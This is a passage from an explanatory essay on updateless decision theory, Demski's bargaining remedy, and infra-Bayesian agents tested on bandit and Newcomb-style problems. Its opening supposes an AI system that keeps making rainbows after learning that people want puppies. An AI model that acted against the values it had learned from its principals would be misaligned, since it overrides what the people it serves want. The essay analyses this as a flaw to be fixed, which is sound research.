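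But people may also care about what the system would have done if it had found the opposite. If they care about that as much as what it actually does, always making rainbows is worth 200 if they value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, averaging 100. Following the evidence still averages 95. UDT therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

Demski's remedy treats the two hypotheses about human values as parties to a bargain. Each one's fallback is what it would get from an agent that updates, and the system chooses the policy with the highest product of gains over those fallbacks. Here neither can gain except at the other's expense, so the puppy hypothesis keeps its 90. One weakness is that if any two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, the product can't rise above zero, because neither can gain without the other losing. The method then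 gives no reason to prefer even changes that would benefit every other hypothesis.

A reader objected that if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is actual, the system should always make rainbows, because they are easier to make. Demski replied that this would be true if humans really valued rainbows and the alternative equally. If the even odds instead reflect doubt about which of the two humans value, always making rainbows risks a disaster that the system could have avoided.

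It is unclear whether agents able to rewrite themselves would keep compromises like these. An agent that expects to update later may prefer to become fully updateless now. But in 2024 Demski knew of no proof that even a UDT agent would keep its own decision theory. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results, for several versions of UDT, on when an agent would keep its decision theory.

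### Do acts and policies answer to different standards?

UDT depends so much on its prior that one might conclude it was never a rival to CDT. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that theories like UDT are "not playing the same game" as CDT and suggests calling them commitment theory. On this view, UDT is a theory of which commitments to make, and an agent that never made such a commitment has no reason to act on an old prior.

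Demski's essay *Coherent Care* rejects this division of labour, partly because UDT gives better results on average. That argument requires what the essay calls calibration, which means that the probabilities an agent uses in its decisions match what happens to agents that decide that way. If the probabilities aren't calibrated, Demski thinks it would be unfair to blame a decision theory for bad results.

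The condition excludes cases in which UDT's prior is wrong, and in those cases CDT can do better on average, as in the last column of the weekly game. Demski acknowledges that real agents can be deeply mistaken and thinks a more realistic theory would replace calibration with guarantees about how well an agent learns. Until someone provides such guarantees, the argument from average results supports UDT only for agents that already have a good prior.

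Demski also describes a possible middle position. An agent may want money in the actual world, whichever that turns out to be, and so treat the result of Omega's toss as part of what it cares about. It could then refuse to pay without its decisions working against a shared purpose. An agent that was certain of its values from the start would pay. Demski hasn't worked this out in detail, but it would make updatelessness partly a question of values and partly support those who think a person can reasonably refuse Omega.

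### Planning for the worst prior

An agent that doesn't trust any one prior can use a set of them and choose the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, takes this approach where the agent has no good basis for probabilities. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agents of this kind for simple repeated choices.

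Each member of the agent's set scores a policy as

λ × (expected return) + b,

and the agent goes by the lowest score. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds the return it expected from them to *b* instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices in line with its original plan. If Omega's coin lands tails, for example, the $5,000 that a policy of paying was expected to earn on heads moves into *b*. The total stays at $4,950 before rescaling, so an agent with a single prior pays, as UDT does.

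Aryal and colleagues first checked that the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one when its set has only one member. They then gave it two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step, between 30% and 70% for the first and between 40% and 80% for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per pull. It can fall short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for an agent whose prior led it to the first arm. This is a weak test because, as Aryal and colleagues note, an ordinary agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

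In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor is more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. Because the agent was told the payoffs and the accuracy, this result shows that the design can handle predictors but doesn't show that it can cope with a poor prior.

In the most informative experiment, the agent chose between two arms, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%, without knowing which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm was also a trap, with a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported figures imply a 1% chance per pull and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better but planned for the worst case on whether the world was risky. Regret in the table is the expected return lost compared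 with an agent that knew the truth.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Planning for the worst case protected the agent where a badly wrong prior was disastrous. In mostly safe worlds, it greatly reduced the agent's reward, because the agent gave up the better arm on almost every pull to avoid a trap that was rarely there.

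The prior had to be very wrong to do this much harm. In a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm yields 9.6 less on average than the other arm, and in a safe world it yields 0.4 more. Once a Bayesian agent knows which arm pays out more often, it will therefore avoid that arm if it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%. A prior of 5% would have made the agent cautious, even though the true share of risky worlds was 99%.

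The infra-Bayesian agent also depends on which possibilities its designers put in the set. It avoided the trap because they had included risky worlds, and it would have had no protection without them. If they had included every disaster they could think of, it might have found no arm worth pulling. The choice of set also matters when Omega asks for $100 against a prize of $10,000, because an agent that plans for the worst case pays only if every prior in its set gives heads a probability above 1 in 101.
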